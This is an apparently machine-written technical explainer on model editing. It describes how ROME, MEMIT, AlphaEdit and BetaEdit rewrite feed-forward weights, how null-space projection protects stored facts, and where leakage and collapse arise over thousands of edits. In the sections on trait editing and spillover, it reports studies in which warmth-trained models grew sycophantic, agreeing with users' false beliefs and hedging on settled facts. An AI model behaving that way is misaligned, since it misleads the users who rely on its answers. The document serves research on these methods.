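# Null-space constraints for editing traits and values in language models

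## Editing a fact and editing a trait

Model editing changes what a trained language model does by directly altering a small part of its weights, without further training. Researchers developed it for facts. If a model has learned that someone still holds an office they left years ago, an edit replaces the old answer with the new one. Replacing the answer is easier than leaving everything else in the model unchanged, and null-space constraints are meant to solve this harder problem. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang et al., 2024) changes weights only in directions that the stored activations of protected facts do not use. Developers may want to edit character traits in a similar way, for example to make a model flatter its users less but leave it otherwise unchanged.

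### The feed-forward layer as a store

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector of numbers for each token. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds the outputs of an attention block and a feed-forward block to every vector. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, while the feed-forward block uses only that token's vector. The running total at a token is called the residual stream, and the model predicts the next token from the total at the last position.

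The feed-forward block multiplies its input x by a matrix A, applies a simple nonlinear function σ, and multiplies the result by a second matrix W. The intermediate vector k = σ(Ax) is typically four times as long as x. The output m = Wk has the same length as x and goes into the residual stream.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading this block as a memory. In their account, each row of the first matrix detects a pattern in the text, and a matching part of the second matrix holds what the block should add when that pattern appears. They sampled 160 of these detectors from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 snippets of text that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students looked for patterns in the snippets and found at least one for every detector. One detector in the first layer responded to text ending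 in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to passages about television shows. The memories act in combination. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the 4,096 memories in a layer, and in at least about 68 per cent of cases the layer's top-ranked next word differed from the top-ranked word of every individual memory in it.

Fact editors also use the idea of a store but define its parts differently. A *key* is the whole activation vector k that enters W at a given token, and a *value vector* (unrelated to moral values) is the vector that W returns for it. W then works as a linear associative memory. If the columns of a matrix K are many keys and the columns of a matrix V are their value vectors, W is the matrix that brings WK closest to V. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the layer in much the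 same terms and presents this as one interpretation of it. Even without this interpretation, a change to W that leaves Wk the same also leaves the block's output for that key the same, whatever the key represents.

### One fact, from prompt to weight change

Locate-then-edit methods find the layer where a model recalls a fact and rewrite W there. An early one is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. *Personality Editing for Language Models through Adjusting Self-Referential Queries* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an ordinary edit request, which is to make the model answer Marseille instead of Paris when asked for the capital of France. Editing researchers like false targets of this kind because the unedited model gives them a low probability, so if the edited model produces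 the false answer, the edit must be the cause.

The editor first splits the fact into a subject (France), a relation (has as its capital) and an object (Paris, to be replaced with Marseille).

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find where to edit. They ran a model on a factual prompt, ran it again with noise on the subject's tokens so that it tended to lose the answer, and then restored single internal states to their clean values to see how much of the right answer's probability returned. Over 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token the feed-forward blocks mattered far more than attention, with a peak effect of 6.6 points against 1.6. ROME therefore edits a feed-forward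 block in a middle layer and takes its key at the subject's last token, here "France". In the larger model GPT-J, the default is layer 6, chosen from averaged tracing results. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), which records this default, describes surprising differences between locating a fact by tracing and editing it, so a successful edit at some layer is weak evidence that the fact is stored there.

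The key k is the average of the vectors that enter W at "France" when the model runs on 50 short random openings, each followed by that word. Gradient descent finds the value vector v, which makes the model continue "The capital of France is" with "Marseille" when substituted for the block's real output at "France". The search also penalises any change in how the model completes "France is a", because the key stands for France in general and much else that the model knows about France passes through the same spot.

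Then W changes in one step. Let C be the matrix KKᵀ, a summary of how keys are spread over ordinary text, which ROME estimates from Wikipedia, and let u = C⁻¹k. The new matrix is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, so "France" now yields the vector that leads to Marseille. For any other key q, the output changes by (v − Wk) · (uᵀq)/(uᵀk). This change is always along v − Wk, and its size depends on how much q overlaps with u. ROME's choice of u makes the total change over the Wikipedia keys as small as a single exact edit allows, but the formula doesn't guarantee that the change is zero for any particular key.

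The edit also works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues point out that a model stores "A is the landmark of B" separately from "B has the landmark A". By the same logic, the edited model may not complete "Marseille is the capital of" with "France".

ROME edits one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced its successor, MEMIT, which edits thousands at once and spreads the changes over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). For each fact, MEMIT first computes a target for the residual stream at the subject's last token after the last of these layers. It then edits the layers from lowest to highest, with each supplying a roughly equal share of the change needed to reach this target. It recomputes the keys after each edit because changing one layer alters the inputs to the layers above it.

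Within a layer MEMIT solves a single least-squares problem that adds together the error on the new facts and the error on old keys. The solution is

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where Δ is the change to W, K₁ holds the new keys, R holds the gap between the value vectors the editor wants and those W currently returns, and C₀ stands in for the old keys. Nobody has a list of everything a model learned in training, so C₀ is again an estimate from a sample of text, multiplied by a weight that the editor sets by hand (15,000 is typical). A heavier weight shields old associations better and lets new ones in less readily. The compromise works well for facts in bulk. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the MEMIT model gave the new answer 96.7 per cent of the time. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, managed 21.0 per cent, and it had wrecked the model on unrelated questions as well: 0.9 per cent right, against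 27.0 before any edit and 26.6 after MEMIT.

### How editors score a fact edit

*Efficacy* is the share of edits after which the model prefers the new answer on the prompt the editor used. *Generalisation* is the same share on rephrased prompts, and it exposes an edit that has only taught the model to repeat one sentence. *Specificity* is the share of prompts about similar subjects on which the model keeps its old answer. Meng and colleagues measured all of them on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false facts that they built for the purpose. Their results for GPT-2 XL, in per cent, compare ROME with ordinary fine-tuning of one layer:

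| Score | What it would test in the French example | Unedited | Fine-tuning | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | "The capital of France is" now favours Marseille | 22.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Generalisation | So does "France's seat of government is in" | 24.7 | 87.9 | 96.4 |
| Specificity | "The capital of Germany is" still favours Berlin | 78.1 | 40.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning taught the model every new fact but corrupted a large share of the neighbouring ones. How much of this damage the specificity score detects depends on which neighbours are tested. CounterFact tests subjects that share the edited fact's relation and old answer, such as Kobe Bryant when the edit changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball. The older benchmark zsRE tests one unrelated fact drawn at random, and every editor in the comparison, good or bad, scored within a point of the unedited model on it. Meng and colleagues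 concluded that the zsRE score is not a sensitive measure of damage.

### What a trait edit changes

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) asked their models questions in this form: "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The reply depends on the stored fact about France and on sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what the user believes. An editor can reach the fact through the token "France", but the sycophancy would work the same way if the question were about a drug dose.

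A *trait edit* is a lasting change to a model's weights meant to alter one disposition, such as sycophancy, extraversion or a moral value, across many prompts. A fact has a subject, a relation and an object, and it is relevant to few of the prompts a model receives. A trait has no subject token, and it can affect the response to most of the prompts a user might type, including its tone, what the model concedes and which of two defensible answers it picks. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, which introduced ROME, did not test trait edits, and it acknowledges that it did not examine logical, spatial or numerical knowledge either.

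Researchers who apply fact-editing methods to traits therefore have to choose something to stand in for the subject. Hwang and colleagues, who call personality "inherently diffuse", use the word "I". Their edit requests are questionnaire items with first-person answers, so that a model that said it was usually persuaded by emotion comes to say it is persuaded by facts. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, applies ROME's update at the last token of the phrase that describes the action. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Personality For Large Language Models*, make the task more like editing a fact by tying each edit to one topic, such as the band Coldplay, and aim to leave the model's opinions on all other topics unchanged. Each choice gives the edit a specific location but limits its scope. A flattering answer need not contain the word "I", and a model that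 is neurotic about only one topic hardly has a neurotic character.

Steering vectors can also alter a disposition, without changing the model's weights. A steering vector is a direction in activation space, usually the difference between a model's average activations on text that shows a behaviour and on text that does not. Adding the vector to the residual stream during generation strengthens the behaviour, and subtracting it weakens the behaviour.

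### Spillover

*Spillover* is any change an edit causes outside its target, whether in other traits, knowledge or ability. For example, Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to change the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. With two of the older editing methods they compared, the model's output then also placed Robert Millikan, another physicist, in medicine. With ROME, the output still described Millikan as an astronomer, the same error the model made before the edit.

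The warmth study is a good example for traits, although it used ordinary fine-tuning rather than an edit to one matrix. Ibrahim and colleagues took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations, rewrote the model's side of each to be warmer while keeping the content the same, and trained five models on the result. The models became warmer, but their error rate on questions of fact, medicine and disinformation was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models', and the gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The range in the abstract is higher, at 10 to 30 points, and *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, the version *Nature* published in April 2026, repeats it. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) includes sample answers to a question about whether the Apollo landings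 were authentic. The original model said yes, while the warm one began by mentioning the many differing opinions on the matter.

As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on a cold rewriting of the same conversations. Errors rose by at most 3 points and in some conditions fell by as much as 13, so the damage came from warmth rather than from training as such. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and arithmetic, apart from one small model that lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test, so someone who checked only those tests would have found almost no spillover.

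Warmth is not a special case. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, pushed three models towards each of 24 traits in turn, by prompting or by training, and measured all the others each time. On average, an untargeted trait shifted about a quarter as much as the targeted one. That figure pools the prompted and trained runs, but the ratio stayed between 0.20 and 0.31 within every method. Some of the connections are hard to guess. For example, fine-tuning for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Part of this effect may come from the training examples, since no natural piece of text expresses only one trait. Hunter and colleagues say they cannot cleanly separate that part from the model's own contribution.

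Someone editing a language model to say that Marseille is the capital of France can list the related facts that should stay the same, and can sample many thousands of other facts from an encyclopedia to protect as well. There is no comparable source for the honesty, tact and caution that someone would want to preserve when making a model less sycophantic. It is unclear whether a constraint that protects a list of facts can also protect the rest of a model's character.

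## How the null-space constraint works for facts

MEMIT only penalises changes on old keys, so it can damage some old facts to fit the new ones better. When Meng and colleagues varied the penalty on GPT-J, the combined score for efficacy, generalisation and specificity peaked at a weight of about 10,000. When MEMIT made 10,000 CounterFact edits in one batch with the weight at 15,000, efficacy reached 98.9 per cent, but specificity fell from 83.5 to 73.7.

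Sequential editing is a harder test because each round of edits starts from weights that earlier rounds have damaged. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that specificity declined continuously as MEMIT edited up to 2,000 CounterFact facts in GPT-J one at a time.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) presents ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one problem, in which the new fact is an exact requirement for ROME and an approximate goal for MEMIT. MEMIT penalises damage to old keys, whereas AlphaEdit makes preserving them an exact requirement and fits the new facts as well as it can within that constraint.

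### The idea in continual learning

The method comes from research on continual learning, where a network learns one task after another and tends to lose the earlier ones. *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Adam-NSCL algorithm to prevent this loss in image classifiers. Suppose the columns of a matrix X are the inputs that one layer received during the old tasks, and Δ is a change to the layer's weights. If ΔX = 0, the layer still returns its old outputs for those inputs, so the next layer receives the same inputs as before. If every layer's change meets this condition, the whole network gives its old answers on the old tasks.

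The directions orthogonal to every column of X form the *null space*, and a change confined to them satisfies ΔX = 0. Adam-NSCL finds them without storing X. It keeps a running average of XXᵀ, which has the same null space and a size that depends only on the layer's width. At each training step, an ordinary optimiser computes an update, and the algorithm removes the part outside the null space before applying it. If this projection removes the whole update, the network can't learn from that step.

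Real inputs usually have some component in every direction, so Wang and colleagues build an approximate null space from the least-used directions. In a standard image classifier, the directions they selected accounted for less than 5 per cent of the total in XXᵀ at every layer.

*Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) compares Adam-NSCL with EWC, an older method that penalises changes to important weights. On three image benchmarks, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 3.0, 3.7 and 7.2 percentage points with Adam-NSCL and by 2.8, 3.7 and 6.7 points with EWC. But Adam-NSCL's average accuracy over all tasks was 4 to 7 points higher, so on these benchmarks the projection let the network learn more with about the same amount of forgetting.

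Researchers still use null-space constraints and acknowledge their limitations. *LibContinual* (2025), a software library and review, describes Adam-NSCL as strictly avoiding interference but limited in its ability to learn. *Learning in the Null Space* (2026) trains each new task only in the low-energy directions of earlier inputs, which guarantees that the change in old outputs is bounded but not that it is zero.

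### Building the projector

AlphaEdit (Fang et al., ICLR 2025) applies the same projection to the matrix W in a few feed-forward blocks. In LLaMA3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, it edits layers 4 to 8.

The editor first collects the *preserved set* K₀, a sample of keys whose outputs the edit must leave unchanged. Fang and colleagues describe it as the keys for about 100,000 subject–relation–object triplets picked at random from Wikipedia, with each key forming one column of a matrix. They don't specify which sentences express the triplets or at which token the editor reads the key, even in the appendix on implementation. They cite MEMIT for the procedure, but MEMIT uses 100,000 samples of running text from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The algebra is the same either way, but it is unclear whether the constraint protects keys for the subjects of facts or for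 ordinary words in Wikipedia text.

A matrix with 100,000 columns is awkward to decompose, so the editor computes the much smaller square matrix K₀K₀ᵀ, which has the same null space. If a direction x is orthogonal to every key, then xᵀK₀ = 0, so xᵀK₀K₀ᵀ = 0. Conversely, if xᵀK₀K₀ᵀ = 0, then multiplying by x gives xᵀK₀K₀ᵀx = 0. This number is the squared length of K₀ᵀx, so K₀ᵀx = 0.

Next the editor splits K₀K₀ᵀ into eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions in the space of keys. The eigenvalue of each direction is the sum of the squared components of all the preserved keys along it, so it measures how heavily the preserved keys use that direction. A direction in the exact null space has an eigenvalue of zero. Since eigenvalues are rarely zero in practice, Fang and colleagues discard every eigenvector whose eigenvalue is above 0.01 and keep the rest as the columns of a matrix Û. The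 *projector* is

P = ÛÛᵀ

Multiplying a key by P leaves only the part of the key that lies along the kept directions. If those directions form the exact null space, then PK₀ = 0, and for any change Δ

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

so every preserved key keeps its value vector. With the cut-off at 0.01, PK₀ is small instead of zero. The resulting change in the outputs for preserved keys is *leakage*, one of the reasons the guarantee weakens in practice.

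P multiplies Δ on the right, so it acts on the incoming key before Δ does. This makes it an *input-side constraint*, which limits which inputs the update affects but not the direction in which the update can move the output. An editor can therefore assign any new value vector to a key with a large enough part outside the preserved directions.

P depends only on K₀, so the editor computes it once for each layer and reuses it for every later edit. The extra computation is negligible. On LLaMA3-8B, a batch of 100 CounterFact edits took 223.2 seconds with AlphaEdit and 222.5 with MEMIT.

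### Solving for the weight change

Like MEMIT, AlphaEdit finds a target for each fact by gradient descent, with 25 steps on LLaMA3-8B, and spreads the change over the edited layers. For each layer, this gives the same two matrices as in MEMIT's formula. K₁ contains the new keys, and R contains the residuals, which are the gaps that the edit has to close.

The editor then chooses the projected update that minimises the sum of three terms:

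- the squared error on the new facts,
- the squared size of the update,
- the squared change in the outputs for keys from earlier batches of edits, which form a matrix Kₚ.

MEMIT's term for the old keys is no longer needed, since the projection already takes care of them. The solution has a closed form, which Fang and colleagues set beside MEMIT's for sequential editing:

AlphaEdit: RK₁ᵀP (KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

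MEMIT: RK₁ᵀ (KₚKₚᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

The identity matrix I comes from the second term, which statisticians call a ridge term. It keeps the update from growing very large and guarantees that the inverse exists. Its coefficient in AlphaEdit is 1. (The settings in Fang and colleagues' appendix also include a λ of 15,000 for LLaMA3-8B, but that is the symbol for MEMIT's weight on the old keys.)

Both formulas only penalize changes to earlier edits, so AlphaEdit can still damage them. Ruling out such changes entirely would leave less and less room for later edits, because each newly protected key removes one more direction from the null space unless it lies in the span of the directions already protected.

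If MEMIT is given the same ridge term as AlphaEdit, its solution approaches AlphaEdit's with an exact null space as the weight on K₀K₀ᵀ grows without limit. The two methods differ in how they treat directions that the old keys use only lightly. MEMIT penalizes changes along each direction in proportion to how heavily the old keys use it, while AlphaEdit allows changes along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.009 and blocks them along one with an eigenvalue of 0.011.

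### One edit with one key

The formula is easier to read for a single fact with no earlier edits. Let k be the new key, r the residual (the wanted change in the output for k) and λ the coefficient of the ridge term. The update is then

rkᵀP (kkᵀP + λI)⁻¹

To remove the inverse, multiply kᵀP by the matrix in brackets. The result is (kᵀPk + λ)kᵀP, which is just kᵀP times a number. The update therefore simplifies to

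rkᵀP / (kᵀPk + λ)

Write s for kᵀPk. It is the squared length of Pk, the part of the new key that lies outside the preserved directions. Multiplying the update by k gives the change that the edit actually makes to the output for k:

r · s / (s + λ)

The edit achieves a share s/(s + λ) of the change the editor wanted. If λ is 1, the share is 90 per cent when s is 9 and about 1 per cent when s is 0.01. If the key lies entirely within the preserved directions, s is zero and the edit does nothing. For facts, the method depends on subjects such as "France" having keys with a sizeable part outside those directions. This is harder to assume for a trait that affects almost every prompt.

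The editor remeasures the remaining gap before editing each layer, so the edits to layers 5 to 8 can close some of the gap left after layer 4. Any gap left after layer 8 stays, because no later layer is edited.

The same update changes the output for any other key q by

r · kᵀPq / (s + λ)

For a preserved key, Pq is zero, so the change is zero. The same is true of any weighted sum of preserved keys, so a finite sample can protect facts outside it. For every other key, the change depends on how much its unprotected part overlaps with the unprotected part of k.

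When λ is zero, this is ROME's rank-one formula with a different u. ROME uses u = C⁻¹k, which reduces the edit's components along heavily used directions, and AlphaEdit uses u = Pk, which removes those components completely.

### An example in three dimensions

Suppose keys have three entries and W returns a single number. The preserved keys are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so the null space contains only the third direction, and P sets the first two entries of any key to zero. The new key is k = (0.6, 0, 0.8), and the edit should raise its output by 1.

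Without any protection, the smallest update that achieves this is the key itself, (0.6, 0, 0.8). It raises the output for k by 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, but also raises the output for the first preserved key by 0.6.

With the projection, Pk is (0, 0, 0.8) and s is 0.64. At λ = 0 the update is (0, 0, 0.8) / 0.64 = (0, 0, 1.25). The output for k still rises by 1, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, and neither preserved output changes. At λ = 1 the update shrinks to (0, 0, 0.49) and produces 0.64 / 1.64, or 39 per cent, of the intended change. The table also includes a fourth key, (0, 0, 1), which represents a neighbouring fact outside the preserved set.

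| Change in the output for | No protection | Projected, λ = 0 | Projected, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New key (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 1 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Preserved key (1, 0, 0) | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Preserved key (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlisted neighbour (0, 0, 1) | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.49 |

The full projected edit damages the neighbour more than an unprotected edit does. The projected edit can't use the first direction, so it needs a larger component along the third, where the neighbour lies. The ridge term reduces this effect, but it weakens the edit by the same factor.

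MEMIT's formula also gives (0, 0, 1.25) in this example, because changes in the third direction incur no penalty and are enough to make the full edit. The two methods differ when the new fact conflicts with the old ones. If the new key were (1, 0, 0), identical to a preserved key, AlphaEdit would make no change. MEMIT, with equal weights on the old and new keys, would raise the output by 0.5, making half of the wanted edit and damaging the old fact by the same amount. Real keys usually fall between these cases, since old keys use nearly every direction at least a little.

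### Results after 2,000 edits

In their main experiment, Fang and colleagues took 2,000 random facts from CounterFact and edited them into a model in 20 successive batches of 100, without restoring the original weights in between. The scores are percentages:

| Model | Editor | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | Unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
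| | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J | Unedited | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| | MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | Unedited | 22.2 | 24.3 | 78.5 |
| | MEMIT | 94.7 | 85.8 | 60.5 |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.5 | 94.0 | 66.4 |

These are the developers' own figures, and *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) has since tested the method further. AlphaEdit scores best on all three models, but its lead varies a lot. Its efficacy is 33 points higher than MEMIT's on LLaMA3-8B, 5 points higher on GPT-2 XL and 1 point higher on GPT-J.

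MEMIT seems to have broken LLaMA3-8B rather than just failed to insert facts. Each of these scores compares only two answers, so a model whose answers no longer depended on the question would score about 50. MEMIT scored 51.6 for specificity. Its fluency score, which drops when generated text repeats itself, fell from 635 to 437, while AlphaEdit's fell only to 622.

The case studies show the same difference. One edit to GPT-2 XL changed the location of Lower Assam, a region of India, to Romania. When asked how to get there, the model edited with MEMIT produced fragments about seas and islands, while the model edited with AlphaEdit wrote readable sentences that named Bari as the capital of Romania. Bari is in Italy, but the fluency score doesn't penalise factual errors like this.

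RECT, an editor that limits the size of weight updates by regularisation, achieved part of the gain on GPT-J without a null space. It reached a specificity of 72.2 with an efficacy of 98.8, which closes about three quarters of the specificity gap between MEMIT and AlphaEdit. However, its edits carried over less well to rephrased prompts than AlphaEdit's (86.6 per cent against 96.4). Adding the projection to existing editors gives better evidence of its effect. When Fang and colleagues added it, as a line of code, to MEMIT, RECT and a third editor, PRUNE, editing scores improved by 28 per cent on average and scores on general abilities by 43 per cent.

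The AlphaEdit paper measured general abilities with six language tests, covering sentiment, paraphrase, grammar, two kinds of logical inference and broad knowledge. After 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit, LLaMA3-8B performed at its original level on all of them. With the other editors, its scores were approaching zero after 2,000 edits.

Some results are much weaker. On phi-1.5, a smaller model, AlphaEdit's efficacy was only 70.8 per cent. A small s would produce this shortfall, but Fang and colleagues don't report s, so the cause could be something else. Edited models also rarely answered correctly when a question required combining an edited fact with other facts. On MQuAKE, a benchmark of such questions, GPT-J answered 5.0 per cent correctly after AlphaEdit and 3.4 per cent after MEMIT. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it answered 9.1 and 6.1 per cent correctly.

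### Why neighbouring facts still change

Editing LLaMA3-8B with AlphaEdit lowered its specificity from 89.5 to 67.9. The model preferred the false answer on about one neighbouring prompt in ten before editing and about one in three afterwards. AlphaEdit avoided 43 per cent of the specificity loss that MEMIT caused on this model, 61 per cent on GPT-J and 33 per cent on GPT-2 XL. Readers might expect a method that leaves preserved knowledge unchanged to avoid more of the loss.

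The constraint guarantees unchanged outputs only for the keys in K₀ and their weighted sums, but the specificity score tests other facts. One CounterFact edit changes the location of Acolman Municipality from Mexico to Poland, and its neighbouring prompts test the locations of Guadalajara, Cancún and Nuevo León. Some of these places may be in the Wikipedia sample, but the editing method includes no check for this. If the key for Guadalajara has a part outside the preserved directions, and that part resembles the corresponding part of Acolman's key, the edit also shifts the model's answer for Guadalajara towards Poland. Two places in the same country plausibly have similar keys. Each shift may be small, but the effects accumulate over 2,000 edits.

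AlphaEdit preserved unrelated facts much better. On zsRE, which tests a random unrelated question, LLaMA3-8B scored 31.9 per cent before editing and 32.6 after AlphaEdit, compared with 18.5 after MEMIT. The zsRE score is poor at detecting mild damage, but it would have revealed damage as large as MEMIT's. This pattern fits the formula, since an unrelated key should overlap little with the new one outside the preserved directions.

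Fang and colleagues also varied the size of the preserved set. When they built K₀ from only a tenth of the usual data, specificity on LLaMA3-8B dropped from 67.9 to 56.1, while efficacy dropped only from 98.9 to 95.2. A smaller sample marks fewer directions as used, so edits still have enough directions available, but neighbouring facts lose protection. Specificity also fell from 75.5 to 68.0 on GPT-J and from 66.4 to 58.1 on GPT-2 XL. For each of these two models, the published specificity scores at a fifth and a tenth of the data are identical to two decimal places, so the low end of the curves may contain a copying error, but the decline is already clear with larger samples. These results suggest that coverage matters, but they don't rule out leakage as a further cause, because the experiment didn't measure how far the outputs for keys inside K₀ had moved.

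The constraint can also protect a key without protecting the model's answer. Adam-NSCL's proof works because it covers everything that each layer receives from the old tasks, but a language model's answer draws on every token in the prompt through attention. Suppose K₀ contains the key for "Guadalajara" but not the key for some earlier word in the prompt. An edit in layer 4 can change the output at that earlier word, and attention in layer 5 can then pass the change on to "Guadalajara". The key that enters W there differs slightly from the one in K₀, so the equation (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ no longer applies to it exactly.

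## Where the guarantee weakens in practice

AlphaEdit's guarantee holds exactly only if some direction is orthogonal to every preserved key, and usually none is. A key in LLaMA3-8B has 14,336 entries, and the preserved set has about 100,000 keys, enough that every direction overlaps with at least one of them. K₀K₀ᵀ then has full rank, so none of its eigenvalues is zero and its null space contains only the zero vector. Projecting onto this null space would block every edit, so AlphaEdit treats small eigenvalues as zero.

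### How the cut-off trades room for leakage

Raising the cut-off gives the editor more directions to work in, but preserved keys have larger components in the added directions. In the three-dimensional example, adding a third preserved key, (0, 0, 0.09), to the first two makes the eigenvalues of K₀K₀ᵀ 1, 1 and 0.0081. With the cut-off at 0.01, the third direction counts as free, and the full edit (0, 0, 1.25) changes the output for the added key by 0.11. With the cut-off at 0.005, no direction is free and the edit has no effect.

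The same choice appears in the general case. Write τ for the cut-off, and let ‖·‖ be the size of a matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The squared change in the outputs for all preserved keys is a sum over the kept directions. Each direction contributes its eigenvalue times the squared size of the update along it. Every kept eigenvalue is below τ, so

‖ΔPK₀‖² ≤ τ‖ΔP‖²

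For an update of the same size, lowering τ from 0.01 to 0.0001 cuts the largest possible change in old outputs to a tenth. It also removes directions from the null space, so s, the squared length of the new key's unprotected part, shrinks and the edit has less of the intended effect. The limit grows with the size of the update, so a large edit, or many small ones that add up, can still disturb old outputs.

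*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) cites a cut-off of 0.02 for AlphaEdit, twice the value in the AlphaEdit paper. Its tuning experiments vary other settings but not the cut-off, so they don't show how steep the trade-off is in a real model.

### Leakage over thousands of edits

Liu, Liu and Li measure leakage as

‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖

where V₀ contains the outputs for the preserved keys before any edit and Δ is the sum of all edits so far. They made 2,000 successive CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B and found that AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing and was often larger than MEMIT's. This happened both with and without AlphaEdit's penalty on changes to earlier edits.

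This result is less surprising because MEMIT directly penalizes squared leakage on old keys, while AlphaEdit relies mainly on the ridge term to limit changes along directions where old keys have small components.

Their own editor, BetaEdit, keeps the projection and restores the penalty. For one batch of edits the update becomes

RK₁ᵀP (λ₂I + (K₁K₁ᵀ + λ₁K₀K₀ᵀ)P)⁻¹

where λ₁ is the weight of the penalty and λ₂ that of the ridge term. With λ₁ at 0 or 10, efficacy and specificity on LLaMA3-8B both fell almost to zero over 5,000 edits. With λ₁ at 10,000, specificity stayed high but efficacy suffered. BetaEdit also recomputes P every 1,000 edits so that it covers the keys of earlier edits. Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEdit*, update P more cheaply, by removing only the directions that each new batch has used.

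The table gives the percentage efficacy of three editors, all of which penalise changes to earlier edits. Liu, Liu and Li made the CounterFact edits one at a time. Their score is stricter than the AlphaEdit paper's because the new answer has to be the model's most probable answer, not just more probable than the old one.

| Edits | Editor | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-4B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | MEMIT | 99.3 | 97.0 | 97.8 |
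| | AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 98.5 | 98.9 |
| | BetaEdit | 96.8 | 98.0 | 98.8 |
| 5,000 | MEMIT | 87.1 | 85.3 | 74.5 |
| | AlphaEdit | 0 | 0 | 95.9 |
| | BetaEdit | 89.0 | 90.3 | 96.6 |
| 10,000 | MEMIT | 0 | 0 | 27.2 |
| | AlphaEdit | 0 | 0 | 82.6 |
| | BetaEdit | 73.2 | 78.5 | 86.0 |

The zeros come from broken models. After 5,000 edits with AlphaEdit, LLaMA3-8B scored 10 per cent on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, compared with 59 per cent with BetaEdit.

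Leakage can't be the only cause. When Liu, Liu and Li restored the penalty but left P fixed, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-4B still collapsed within 5,000 CounterFact edits. Edits also interfere with one another. Liu, Liu and Li prove that penalising changes to earlier edits keeps the total weight change smaller, provided no two edits change the weights in opposing directions. By the inequality above, a smaller total change also lowers the limit on leakage.

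### Repeating and extending the original tests

In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan repeated the main experiment with the published code. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, efficacy was 99.3 per cent on LLaMA3-8B, 99.5 on GPT-2 XL and 99.8 on GPT-J, and specificity was within about a point of the original figures. They then tested AlphaEdit on five other models. Efficacy was 99.8 per cent on Qwen2.5-3B and over 90 on two small Llama 3.2 models, but only 48.9 on Phi-3 and 45.3 on Gemma-2.

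The Phi-3 figure is weak evidence against null-space editing. The model scored 46.4 before any edit, and after "The capital of France is" it gave Berlin a slightly higher probability than Paris, with both below 0.02 per cent. Comparing two such small probabilities gives a nearly random result, whether or not an edit has worked. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that Phi-3's merged weight matrices cause errors in the step that locates facts. They didn't test this, and the matrix AlphaEdit edits is still separate in Phi-3. They also suggest that this chat model may not readily complete bare sentences.

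Gemma-2 is a clearer failure. The unedited model gave Paris a probability of 20 per cent and Berlin 0.01 per cent, so the specificity score does work on it, and editing lowered that score from 86.1 to 55.2. Suresh and Hariharan suspect a normalisation step that rescales the feed-forward block's output before it enters the residual stream. They argue that this step undermines the projection's guarantee, but if W's output for a preserved key hasn't changed, the rescaled output hasn't either. The problem more likely lies in the new facts, because the editor calculates the required change as though W's output went straight into the residual stream. Rescaling could also magnify any leakage.

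Their longer runs are harder to interpret. After 5,000 edits, efficacy was between 48 and 50 per cent on all four models they tested, about what a broken model would score. After 10,000 edits, efficacy was still about 48 per cent on GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 3B, but 69.4 per cent on LLaMA3-8B and 97.8 per cent on GPT-J.

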